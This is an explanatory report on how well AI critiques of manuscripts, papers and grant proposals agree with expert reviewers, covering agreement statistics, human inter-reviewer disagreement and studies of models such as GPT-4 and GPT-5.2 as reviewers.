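# How well AI critique of manuscripts matches the judgments of expert editors and reviewers

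## What a critique contains and how agreement with experts is measured

In a manuscript critique, an expert reads a text before it is published or funded, explains its faults to the author or to whoever must decide, and often recommends a decision. Publishers, scientific journals and research funders have long relied on specialists for this work. Since about 2023, large language models (programs that generate text in response to written instructions) have been able to take in a whole manuscript and write a credible review. An AI reviewer is a model that does this, alone or with tools such as web search. Some venues already use AI reviewers on a large scale. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI conference AAAI ran one on all 22,977 main-track submissions to its 2026 meeting.

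Comparing an AI reviewer with an expert is hard because a critique has several parts, and a reviewer can do well at one and badly at another. Experts also often disagree considerably with each other, so any measure of agreement between AI and experts needs to be compared with the agreement between two human experts on the same task.

### Who judges manuscripts

A fiction editor at a publishing house or magazine decides whether to accept a manuscript. An accepted manuscript may then receive a developmental edit, which gives advice on structure, character, pacing and purpose rather than correcting sentences. Authors may also hire an editor privately for this. The editor usually writes a long letter and adds notes in the margins. This critique has no standard form and seldom includes a score, which makes it hard to analyze statistically.

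At scientific journals, peer reviewers, who are researchers in the same field, write reports on a paper. The editor then makes a decision based on the reports and their own reading of the paper, according to BMC Biology's *Making an Editorial Decision*, and explains it in a decision letter. PLOS, an open-access publisher, expects that letter to state the required revisions or, for a rejection, to explain which publication criteria the paper failed to meet.

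Computer science conferences use a more rigid form. NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, asks reviewers to assess quality, clarity, significance and originality, but what these criteria require depends on the type of paper. A theory paper needs no experiments, for example, and a negative result has to be surprising, so a sound but predictable one fails on originality. Area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee the reviewers, make the initial accept or reject decisions, and reviewers who all agree are rarely overruled.

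Grant panels judge a plan, so their members must also estimate whether the work will succeed. Panellists typically score each proposal, discuss the contested ones and rank them all, and the funder pays for projects from the top of the list until the money runs out. NeurIPS uses a similar process, on a smaller scale, for proposals to run a competition. Reviewers consider whether the timeline is realistic and whether the team can deliver, choose one of six recommendations from Strong Reject (1) to Strong Accept (6), and rate their own confidence.

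### The steps of a critique

All of these people go through roughly the same steps: they read, find faults, judge how severe the faults are, advise the author and give a verdict. If the detective's brother drops out of a crime novel after chapter nine, an editor has to read closely enough to remember him and notice that nothing explains his absence. The editor then judges the fault's severity by considering whether readers will care. The advice might be to cut the brother or to give him a part in the ending. The verdict is whether to buy the book, and the missing brother may have little effect on it.

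A reviewer can fail at any of these steps while managing the others. Someone who skips a paper's supplementary files may demand an analysis that those files already contain. Judging how serious a fault is takes a separate skill from spotting it, because severity depends on what is normal in the field or genre. Nature Chemistry's *The perfect peer* suggests that referees sort their requests by how much depends on them: work that the paper's specific claims need, work that would allow broader conclusions, and experiments that are merely interesting. A review that doesn't separate these kinds of request leaves the author to sort them.

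In this report, a criticism is one point about one aspect of a manuscript, and a review usually contains several. A verdict is the overall score or the recommendation to accept, reject or fund.

To get a critique from a language model, a user gives it the manuscript and a prompt, or written instructions. The prompt can be a single line asking for a review. Kim and colleagues wrote a much longer one for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. They gave each model the paper, its figures and any supplementary files and computer code, and allowed at most five criticisms, the most significant first. A paper without significant faults could receive none. Each criticism had to state a claim and support it with evidence, including exact quotations. The models worked through a checklist: read everything, draft possible criticisms, try to run the code, search for related research, then check that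 every point was correct and important. They applied the criteria of the journal *Nature*, with validity ranked first and clarity last. This prompt covers reading, finding faults and ranking them by severity, but not giving advice or a verdict, so its results bear on only part of what an editor does.

Other systems divide the job among several copies of a model. The survey *Can AI Be a Good Peer Reviewer?* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes one named MARG, in which a leader coordinates workers that specialise in experiments, clarity or impact.

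### Agreement on labels: percent agreement, kappa and AC1

Suppose two experts check 100 criticisms and label each one correct or incorrect, with these results:

| | Judge B: correct | Judge B: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A: correct | 82 | 7 | 89 |
| Judge A: incorrect | 7 | 4 | 11 |
| Total | 89 | 11 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items that both judges label the same way. Here it is (82 + 4) / 100, or 86%.

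That figure includes some luck. Two judges who call nearly everything correct will agree most of the time even if neither pays attention. Cohen's kappa, the most widely used correction, subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each judge gives each answer. Both judges say "correct" 89% of the time, so by chance they would both say it on 0.89 × 0.89 = 0.7921 of the items and both say "incorrect" on 0.11 × 0.11 = 0.0121, for a total of 0.8042. The observed agreement is 0.86, so kappa is (0.86 − 0.8042) / (1 − 0.8042), or about 0.28.

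The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed an alternative, AC1. It has the same overall form and a different chance term. For two labels, with q as the average share of items that the judges call correct:

chance agreement for AC1 = 2 × q × (1 − q)

With q at 0.89, this gives 0.1958, and AC1 is (0.86 − 0.1958) / (1 − 0.1958), or about 0.83. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of psychiatric diagnosis that Gwet co-wrote, gives both formulas. AC1 is based on the idea that judges rate at random only when they are unsure, so the correction for luck should be small when most cases are easy.

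The same table thus gives a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.83. The two statistics differ because nearly all the items fall in one class. As the labels become more lopsided, kappa's chance term approaches 1, which leaves little room for agreement above chance, while AC1's chance term approaches 0. Suppose instead that the labels were evenly split, with 43 criticisms that both judges call correct, 43 that both call incorrect, and the same 14 disagreements. Both chance terms would then equal 0.5, and both statistics would equal 0.72.

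Lopsided tables are common in this field because most criticisms that reviewers write are at least defensible. The example is close to real data. On 908 criticisms that two scientists each rated for correctness, Kim and colleagues report 85.8% agreement, a kappa of 0.28 and an AC1 of 0.82. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) gives a more extreme case. Three evaluators recorded whether each of 57 clinical trials had randomised individuals or whole communities, and they chose "individuals" in 161 of 171 judgments. All three agreed on 84% of the trials, but kappa was 0.04, while AC1 was 0.88.

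Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and both Zec and colleagues and Wongpakaran and colleagues favour AC1. But there is a good argument against it. If two judges each picked 89 of the 100 criticisms at random and labelled them correct, they would agree on about 80% of the items. Kappa would be 0, as it should be, but AC1 would be 0.76, which makes 0.83 look much less impressive.

Kappa is also low because the judges mostly reject different criticisms. Each rejects 11, and only 4 appear on both lists. The judges agree well that most of the criticisms are sound, but they would give an author quite different answers about which ones to ignore. It makes sense to report percent agreement with both statistics, and better still to print the table.

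Researchers often translate these numbers into words using a scale that Landis and Koch made for kappa, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". In *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) consider the scale inappropriate for AC1. They also warn that kappa values cannot be compared reliably across studies, because they depend heavily on the mix of cases. An AI reviewer's kappa on one set of papers therefore cannot be reliably compared with a human kappa from another set.

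### Agreement on order: rank correlation

Scores call for a different measure. Spearman's rank correlation, written rho, runs from −1 to 1 and shows how similarly two judges order the same manuscripts. If no judge gives two manuscripts the same score:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of manuscripts and d is the difference between a manuscript's two ranks. If an editor ranks five stories 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a model ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, four of the ranks differ by one place, the squared differences add up to 4, and rho is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Tied scores, which are common on a six-point scale, share an average rank and need a slightly longer calculation.

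Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores, not their level. Geijer and colleagues distinguish consistency, where one judge may always score lower but puts the items in a similar order, from agreement on the scores themselves. If an expert gives five proposals 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 out of ten and a model gives them 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, rho is 1. A funder who only needs a ranking could use either judge. With a pass mark of 5, though, the expert would pass one proposal and the model all five. A model can therefore have a high rank correlation with experts and still show extreme leniency, the tendency to score more generously than experts do.

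For recommendations on an ordered scale, a weighted form of kappa treats a 6 and a 5 as a smaller disagreement than a 6 and a 1.

### Agreement on criticisms: coverage

Kappa and rank correlation both need a fixed list of items that every judge rates. Free-form reviews have no such list, because each reviewer chooses what to criticise. Coverage gets round this. It is the share of one reviewer's criticisms that another reviewer also raises:

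coverage of A by B = criticisms of A that B also raises / all criticisms of A

Measuring agreement between reviews requires a rule for when two criticisms are the same. Kim and colleagues break each criticism into its target (the part of the paper at issue), the criticism itself (what is wrong with that part) and the evidence. If one reviewer says that Figure 2 lacks error bars and another dislikes its colours, they share a target but make different criticisms. Kim and colleagues count a match only if both the target and the criticism are the same, even if the evidence differs. A looser rule that requires only a shared target gives higher coverage from the same reviews.

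Suppose two reviewers make 8 criticisms each and share 2. Coverage is 2/8, or 25%. Another method compares every criticism in one review with every criticism in the other, which gives 8 × 8 = 64 pairs, of which 2 match, or 3%. The pair figure is bound to be low, because even two identical reviews of 8 distinct criticisms would match on only 8 of the 64 pairs, or 12.5%. Readers therefore need to know which count produced an "overlap" figure. For human reviewers of the same papers, Kim and colleagues report 25.8% by coverage and 3.4% by pairs.

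Low match rates are also sensitive to matching errors. Kim and colleagues used the model GPT-5.4 to classify 65,704 pairs, too many to do by hand. On 164 pairs already labelled by people, the model identified 61 of the 70 true matches and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 pairs as matches. That 3% error rate is about as large as the rate of real matches between human reviewers. Correcting for it lowered the match rate between human reviewers from 6.0% to 3.4%, with an uncertainty range of 0 to 7.7%.

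The length of a review also distorts coverage. If the second reviewer writes 24 criticisms instead of 8, and 4 of them match the first reviewer's list, coverage of the first reviewer doubles to 50%. But the share of matching pairs falls from 3% to 2% (4 of 192), and the share of the second reviewer's criticisms that match falls from a quarter to a sixth. A reviewer who listed every conceivable weakness would approach full coverage, but the review would be of little use.

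When Kim and colleagues raised the limit on GPT-5.4 from 5 criticisms per paper to 15, the average review grew from 3.6 criticisms to 7.4, and its coverage of the human criticisms that experts had endorsed rose from 27% to 42%. An AI judge applying the experts' standards passed 94% of the model's criticisms before the change and 95% after. The longer reviews gave the paper's author more good points, but the model had not become a better critic. Longer reviews can also have lower precision, which is the share of a reviewer's own criticisms that hold up. With a limit of five criticisms, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 39% coverage, and 71% of its criticisms passed. A different reviewing service, running on the same model without a limit, produced nearly 19 criticisms per paper and reached 41% coverage, but only 58% of its criticisms passed. Coverage should therefore be reported together with review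 length and precision.

### Agreeing on a verdict and agreeing on its reasons

Most tests of AI reviewers have compared verdicts, as Kim and colleagues point out, because scores and decisions are easy to collect and count. But a program can match many verdicts without assessing the papers. At a conference that rejects three-quarters of its submissions, a program that rejected everything would agree with 75% of the decisions. Its kappa would be 0, indicating no agreement beyond chance, but its AC1 would be 0.68.

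Even referees who read a paper carefully can reach the same verdict for different reasons. Two referees may both recommend rejection, one because the experiment lacks a control group and the other because an earlier paper had the same result. Their verdicts agree, but the coverage between their reports is zero. An author who hears from only one of them will know to address only one of the two problems. Two referees may also list the same three faults, which makes coverage perfect, but reach different verdicts because they disagree about severity. One thinks the faults are fatal, and the other thinks a month's work would fix them.

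The kind of agreement that matters depends on who will use the critique. An editor sorting a thousand submissions can make good use of a reliable verdict without an explanation. A novelist about to start a third draft needs criticisms that are true of the book, and a score would help little, even if it were accurate.

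## How far expert reviewers and editors agree with one another

NeurIPS has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees to see how often they would agree. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first trial as chairs of the 2014 conference and describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). Both committees accepted 22 papers, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on the other 43. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger trial in 2021, in which the committees were not told that any paper had a duplicate.

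| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees split | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Share of one committee's acceptances that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Share of one committee's rejections that the other accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |
| Correlation between the committees' average scores | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Cohen's kappa, worked out from the counts | 0.33 | 0.34 |

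About half of the accepted papers would change if the conference ran its review again with different people. The 2014 figure is imprecise because each committee accepted only about 40 of the duplicated papers. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would accept between 38% and a little over 60% of the papers the first had accepted. The 2021 trial was five times as large and produced almost the same result.

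In 2021, the committees agreed on 77% of papers, but a program that rejected every paper would have agreed with the average committee just as often. The 77% also includes 118 papers that their authors withdrew after seeing the first reviews. The committees disagreed on 27% of the remaining papers. However, some authors increased the disagreement by replying carefully only to the reviewers who had scored them higher.

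The committees agreed least on the top papers. In 2021, one committee picked 29 papers for talks or other special attention and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were picked by both.

### Journals and funders

*A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. The mean kappa between reviewers was 0.17 and the mean intraclass correlation was 0.34. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the manuscripts, and is roughly the correlation to expect between two reviewers' scores.

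Even 0.34 may be too high. Large studies found less agreement than small ones, probably because small studies with disappointing results tend to go unpublished, and the estimate falls to 0.23 in a model that gives large studies more weight. These figures describe single reviewers, whereas a NeurIPS decision draws on several reviews, a discussion and a chair's judgment, so the higher kappa at NeurIPS does not mean that its reviewers are better.

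Some researchers dispute this. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of a German medical journal, replaced Cohen's kappa with an alternative and found that reviewers agreed substantially on acceptance, though not on rejection. The study recommends AC1 or a similar statistic for measuring reviewer agreement. But AC1 can overstate agreement between judges who pick at random, so changing the statistic doesn't settle how far reviewers agree.

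Reviewers of grant proposals agree about as little as reviewers of manuscripts do. In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. The intraclass correlation for a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Averaging the three to five reviews an application typically received raised it to between 0.50 and 0.65. To reach 0.75, a common threshold for good reliability, the funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application.

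The lowest figures come from studies of grant review at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the US. *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the agency's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. It found no agreement on quality in either the scores or the written critiques. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017), a set of slides from the same project, shows that discussion produced agreement within panels but not between them. Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa, was 0.08 among individual reviewers. After discussion, it was 0.67 within panels and −0.05 between panels.

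A serious objection to the NIH result is that all 25 applications eventually won funding. When proposals are about equally good, reviewers' small errors outweigh the real differences between them. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee demonstrated this in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability* with 72 biomedical proposals that each had three reviewers. Agreement was low among the best-scoring proposals, and sometimes exactly zero, but across all 72 it was 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the estimation method. Their test somewhat exaggerates the effect because they used the same scores to select the best proposals and to measure agreement on them.

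Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had more data on the NIH, with 412 scientists reviewing 48 proposals and about 26 reviews of each proposal. They estimated that the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.2, and that it takes 12 reviews to reach 0.5. This implies a correlation of about 0.08 between two reviewers, close to what Pier's team found. But as in Pier's study, all the proposals had eventually won funding, half of them only after revision. The Norwegian figures are therefore a better baseline for judging a full pool of applications, and the NIH figures are better for choosing among good ones.

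A narrow range of quality can also make reviewers look more reliable than they are. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, report good agreement on 24,897 proposals to a European Union programme, with scores typically about 5 points from their average on a 100-point scale. But scores can be close because reviewers give nearly everything a similar mark. The Foundation Dam, one of the Norwegian funders, had the closest scores of the four but also the lowest intraclass correlation.

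Experts agree more often on what to turn down than on what to accept. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on 81–82% of the weaker applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Some of this gap exists because reviewers are more likely to agree by chance on the more common verdict.

### A prize-winning novel under another name

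Publishing has a well-known hoax but no equivalent of the NeurIPS trials. Jerzy Kosinski's *Steps*, which Random House published in 1968, won the National Book Award in 1969. In 1975 a freelance writer named Chuck Ross typed out 21 pages of it and sent them to four publishers as his own work. All four, including Random House, rejected the pages, according to the Museum of Hoaxes' *Hoaxes Throughout History*. Ross later submitted the whole book under the name Erik Demos. Time's *Polish Joke* reported that 14 publishers and 13 literary agents in all failed to recognise it, and that Random House turned it down again.

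One rejection letter, quoted in Time's *How the publishers got stung*, gives reasons. It came from Houghton Mifflin, which had published three of Kosinski's other novels. The editors admired the writing and even compared it to Kosinski's, but they felt that the manuscript "doesn't add up to a satisfactory whole". This is a fair criticism of a book made of loosely connected episodes. The prize jury presumably noticed the same thing but minded it less.

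The hoax is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. Publishers reject nearly all unsolicited manuscripts, often after a quick look, and Ross sent no other manuscripts for comparison. The publishers also agreed with one another. They disagreed with the prize jury and with Random House's own earlier decision, so the case is little help in estimating how often two editors who read the same novel carefully would disagree. Later studies of creative-writing experts give better figures.

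### Noise, taste and expertise

Some disagreement between reviewers is error, and some reflects knowledge or taste that an author would want to hear about. Hesselberg and colleagues use three categories of noise from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors. Level noise is a reviewer's tendency to score everything higher or lower than others do. Pattern noise is a reviewer's particular reaction to a certain kind of manuscript, and occasion noise is the change in a reviewer's judgment from one day to the next.

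Level noise is the easiest to correct, but removing each reviewer's leniency or strictness reduced disagreement in the Norwegian data by only about 1.5%. In Cortes and Lawrence's model of the 2014 NeurIPS scores, such habits account for about 9% of the variation. The rest is split almost equally between quality on which reviewers agreed and opinions particular to one reviewer. The NIH experiment suggests a larger role for differences in standards. In Hamilton's *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), one of the investigators explains that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

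Most disagreement, then, comes from how particular reviewers judge particular manuscripts. After the 2021 trial, Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs of disputed papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of responses, the chairs said the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In 45% they stood by their own decision, and in 7% they thought the other committee was right. Some committees disagreed because one had found a faulty proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed. Others disagreed about how much a limitation mattered. Averaging the scores is reasonable when reviewers differ over severity, but not when one reviewer out of six has found a faulty proof that the others missed.

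Expertise can increase disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues found about 15% more disagreement among specialists than among general panel members, though they had expected less. Specialists may see problems on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the hardest applications. Bornmann and colleagues cite the argument that an editor who picks a generalist and a specialist will get less agreement but a better-informed decision.

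Taste affects how people judge papers, even when they know the work equally well. Beygelzimer and colleagues report that co-authors disagreed about a third of the time when ranking their joint papers.

Judges can also share a taste that they find hard to put into words. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, trained models to predict acceptances, prizes and readers' votes for 2.8 million texts. Some models used the full text, and others used only scores on criteria that can be stated in words or checked by a program. In peer review, fiction and humour, stated criteria captured 61% to 85% of the preference that the full-text models could predict. The rest can't be pure noise, because noise is unpredictable. It may not be expert judgment either, and Spangher and colleagues don't claim that it is.

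### What a perfect judge could score

An AI reviewer that agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another has matched the human baseline, but this is not the best possible result. Suppose each reviewer's score is the manuscript's true quality plus an error, and that the errors are unrelated to quality and to each other. If r is the correlation between two reviewers, then r is also the share of the variation in one reviewer's scores that comes from true quality:

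r = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

If two reviewers' scores correlate at r, a perfect judge, who rates true quality without error, correlates with one reviewer at the square root of r, because only the reviewer's error lowers the correlation. When r is 0.25, the perfect judge correlates with a reviewer at 0.5, twice as high as another human would.

Averaging several reviewers cancels some of their errors. The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the mean of k reviewers:

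reliability of the mean = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With three reviewers and a correlation of 0.25 between any two reviewers' scores, the reliability of their mean score is 0.75 / 1.5, or 0.5. A perfect judge's scores would correlate with that mean at the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71.

| | Correlation with one reviewer | Correlation with the mean of three |
|---|---|---|
| A different single reviewer | 0.25 | 0.35 |
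| The mean of three different reviewers | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A perfect judge | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A model that correlates at 0.4 with the mean of three reviewers therefore does better than a typical single expert, but is still far from perfect. For the Norwegian funders, the same reasoning gives a ceiling on the correlation of 0.42 to 0.54 with one reviewer, and 0.71 to 0.81 with the average of a typical set of reviews.

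Reviewers' errors are often not independent. If they were, Cortes and Lawrence's variance estimates imply that the average scores of two three-reviewer committees would correlate at about 0.75, but the observed correlation was 0.55. (They compare it with a prediction of 0.50, but that prediction applies to two single reviewers.) One likely reason for the shortfall is that committee members discuss the paper and come to share errors, as the NIH panels seem to have done. The ceiling on the correlation with one committee's average score is then about 0.74, the square root of 0.55, instead of 0.87.

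When reviewers share a bias, a model that has learned it can agree with them more closely than a perfect judge of quality would. Suppose that true quality accounts for only 15% of the variation in each reviewer's scores, and that a common preference for famous laboratories accounts for another 10%. Two reviewers' scores would still correlate at 0.25. A perfect judge of quality would correlate with each reviewer at only 0.39, while a model that had learned both the quality and the preference would reach 0.5.

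### Agreement and truth

As Cortes and Lawrence point out, two committees that accepted papers according to the number of references would agree perfectly and still be wrong. A milder version of this may happen at NIH, where reviewers agreed more about the investigator than about any other criterion Forscher and colleagues examined, possibly because they were counting publications and past grants. Such counts are easy to agree on but may reveal little about the proposed research.

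Later outcomes offer a partial check on reviewers' judgments. For the papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014, Cortes and Lawrence found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and citations seven years later (0.05). For the rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22, which suggests that reviewers were better at spotting weak papers than at ranking good ones. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) likewise found that scores did little to distinguish more productive projects from less productive ones among 102,740 funded grants. The accepted papers and funded grants had already passed a selection, which weakens any correlation, and citations measure influence better than correctness.

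Agreement between experts matters for testing AI because most tests use expert judgments as the answer key. An AI reviewer that finds a real error every referee missed will lose marks for it. In theoretical physics, for example, a model's correct answer could count as wrong because the human solution contains a mistake, but a physicist can settle the dispute by redoing the calculation. No calculation can settle how important a paper is or how good a novel is, so tests of those judgments have to rely on agreement between judges or on outcomes such as citations and sales.

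## Faults in research papers: what AI and human reviewers find

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 in the first large comparison of AI and human criticism of research papers, *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* They wrote a program that extracted a paper's text and captions from its PDF and sent them to the model once, with a prompt for comments on significance and novelty, reasons to accept, reasons to reject, and suggestions for improvement. They ran the program on 3,096 papers that 15 Nature-family journals had accepted and on 1,709 submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, then compared its feedback with the official reviews.

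On the Nature-family papers, 30.85% of GPT-4's comments matched those of an individual human reviewer. The overlap between two human reviewers, adjusted for the number of comments, was 28.58%. For ICLR papers, the two figures were 39.23% and 35.25%. GPT-4's comments were also specific to each paper. When Liang and colleagues swapped its reviews among papers from the same journal and category, the overlap with an individual human reviewer fell from 30.85% to 0.43%.

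These figures measure the share of GPT-4's comments that a human reviewer also made. An author may care more about the share of human comments that GPT-4 also made. For Nature-family papers, GPT-4 made 11% of the comments that only one reviewer had raised, 21% of those that two had raised, and 32% of those that three or more had raised, so it was better at finding faults that several reviewers had noticed.

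GPT-4 also emphasized different things than human reviewers did. In the ICLR reviews, it commented on the implications of the research about 7 times as often as humans did, and on novelty about 11 times less often. It was twice as likely as humans to request experiments on more datasets, while humans were nearly 7 times as likely to request ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system to see what it contributes. Choosing a useful ablation requires a better understanding of the method than asking for another dataset does, because the reviewer has to know which component matters.

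Liang and colleagues also surveyed 308 US researchers who had received GPT-4's comments on their own papers. Of these, 57.4% found the comments helpful or very helpful, and 82.4% found them more useful than those of at least some human reviewers. The participants had volunteered, so they were probably more open to AI feedback than most researchers.

Overlap can't show whether a criticism is right. To find out, someone who knows the field has to check each criticism against the paper.

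### What 45 scientists thought of the criticisms

Kim and colleagues recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers (38 in the physical sciences, 30 in biology and 14 in health). Each paper had up to three official human reviews and one review each from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The AI reviewers read the manuscript as it stood before peer review, and their search tool could not open the publisher's website, where they might have found the finished paper or its reviews.

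The scientists rated each criticism in three stages:

1. Correctness: does the problem exist in the paper, and does the reviewer state it clearly?
2. Significance, for correct criticisms only: would fixing the problem meaningfully improve the paper (2 points), is it a marginal matter such as a typo (1), or would the review be better without it (0)?
3. Evidence, for criticisms that scored at least 1 for significance: do the quotations or references offered support the point?

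A criticism passed all three tests if it was correct, scored 2 for significance and had sufficient evidence. After rating the criticisms, the scientists picked each paper's best and worst human reviewer. The table gives averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Mean significance (0–2) | Sufficient evidence | Passed all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
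| Worst human | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

All three models made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct points were more important. Overall, GPT-5.2 did better than the best human, by a margin plausibly between 3 and 20 percentage points. The other two models showed no statistically significant difference from the best human. The comparison is demanding because the best human is usually the best of two or three reviewers, while GPT-5.2 had one attempt.

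The lead comes mainly from the ratings for significance, on which the scientists agreed least. When two of them rated the same criticism, they chose the same significance level 59.9% of the time (kappa 0.31). The scientists could probably tell which criticisms came from a model, because those had a fixed layout with a claim and annotated quotations. That layout may also explain some of the high marks for evidence.

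Percentages also don't measure how much useful criticism an author receives. Human reviews had no length limit and averaged 8.8 criticisms, whereas the AI reviews could contain at most five and averaged 4.2. The best human reviewers made 544 criticisms that passed all three tests, about twice as many as GPT-5.2, but they also made many more that failed at least one. GPT-5.2 made 259 that passed, about as many as the worst human reviewers, who made 244. These totals count a paper twice if two scientists rated it.

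This may be why the scientists were less impressed by whole reviews than you would expect from the pass rates. They judged GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human's in 48.6% of their assessments, and the other two models' reviews in about 30%.

Kim and colleagues describe the limit of five points as a stricter bar for the AI reviewers. It clearly restricts the total number of good points they can make, but it could raise their pass rate, because the models had to put their most significant points first, while a human who lists many typos lowers their own average. However, raising the limit for the later model GPT-5.4 did not reduce its pass rate, so the effect may be small.

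### The same place, but often a different criticism

An AI reviewer raised 27.1% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and a second human reviewer raised 25.8%. By this measure, an author would lose little if a model replaced one of three human reviewers.

When the comparison covers only which part of the paper reviewers criticised, one AI reviewer matched 64.2% of a human's criticisms, compared with 43.8% for a second human. Three AI reviewers together matched 83.0%, but they made the same criticism in only 46.3% of cases. In the rest of that 83.0%, they raised a different problem with the same part. An author might learn from the AI reviewers that the statistics section has a problem, but not the particular problem the human saw.

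AI reviewers were more likely to raise the human criticisms that mattered most. Of the criticisms that passed all three tests, one AI reviewer raised 36.3% and three raised 59.2%. Similarly, in Liang's older data, GPT-4 was more likely to make a comment if several reviewers had made it. However, *Just Ask the Model*, which compares models with expert evaluators for The Unjournal, a public paper-evaluation service, found that the models identified more of the experts' concerns in some manuscripts than in others.

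About a quarter of the AI criticisms (26.0%) matched nothing in the human reviews. The scientists rated 81.8% of these correct, close to the 84.4% for AI criticisms that a human had also made. The unmatched criticisms were somewhat less likely to be highly significant (57.6% against 63.5%). Adding an AI reviewer to a human panel therefore brings in some valid points that the humans missed.

Adding a second and third AI reviewer brings in fewer new criticisms, because AI reviewers overlap more than human ones. When criticisms from two reviews of a paper were compared in pairs, 20.9% of pairs matched for two AI models and 3.4% for two humans. Part of this sixfold gap arises because the AI reviews are shorter. Multiplying each rate by the average number of criticisms in a review gives about 0.9 matches per criticism between two AI reviews and 0.3 between two human ones, so the gap is still roughly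 threefold. GPT-5.4, which judged whether criticisms matched, made far too few false matches to explain this difference. Some scientists complained about the repetition.

### Field norms and overlooked passages

The scientists also wrote comments, and Kim and colleagues sorted 260 complaints about the AI reviewers into 16 types. The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the AI reviewers didn't know what a field considers normal. The next most common were that they made demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope (46) and that they claimed something was missing when the paper contained it (37).

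A particle-physics paper from CERN illustrates the first type. The physicists measured an asymmetry by fitting a curve to their data. They used simulations to set the values that determine most of the curve's shape, and held those values fixed during the fit. GPT-5.2 objected that outsiders could not reproduce the measurement because the paper did not list the values or provide a machine-readable description of the model.

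The observation was accurate, but the expert who rated it called it irrelevant to this paper. The expert explained that CERN keeps this material internal and that authors are not expected to release it, except in special cases. A specialist reviewer would have known not to ask for it, and one paper's authors can't change how the laboratory publishes. One could still argue that the custom is bad for science and that an outsider is well placed to notice.

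The second example is a clear reading error. A paper projected future air pollution in China from climate-model data that is known to underestimate fine particles in heavily polluted regions. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised the paper for failing to correct this bias, but the authors had corrected it. Lines 489 to 496 describe how they adjusted the modelled values to match observations from 2012 to 2017, and give the equation.

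The AI review criticized the paper for a real weakness of such data, without evidence that the paper had it. Kim and colleagues attribute this error to the way these systems handle long material. When the manuscript, supplementary files and code exceed what a model can process at once, the system replaces some of the text with a summary, and details are lost. An author can refute such a criticism by citing the line numbers, but an editor who trusts the review may hold it against the paper.

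The models' thoroughness also had benefits. Of 132 favourable comments, 45 praised their attention to statistics and methods, and 28 praised their reading of the authors' code. On a paper about using neural networks to model electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 compared the central formula with the algorithm and the released program. The formula had separate terms for electrons of each spin, but the algorithm appeared to multiply two identical terms, so a reader could not tell which version the authors had run. No other reviewer, human or AI, had checked this. The expert admitted that they don't regularly read code because it takes too long.

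### Why significant criticisms can still be too severe

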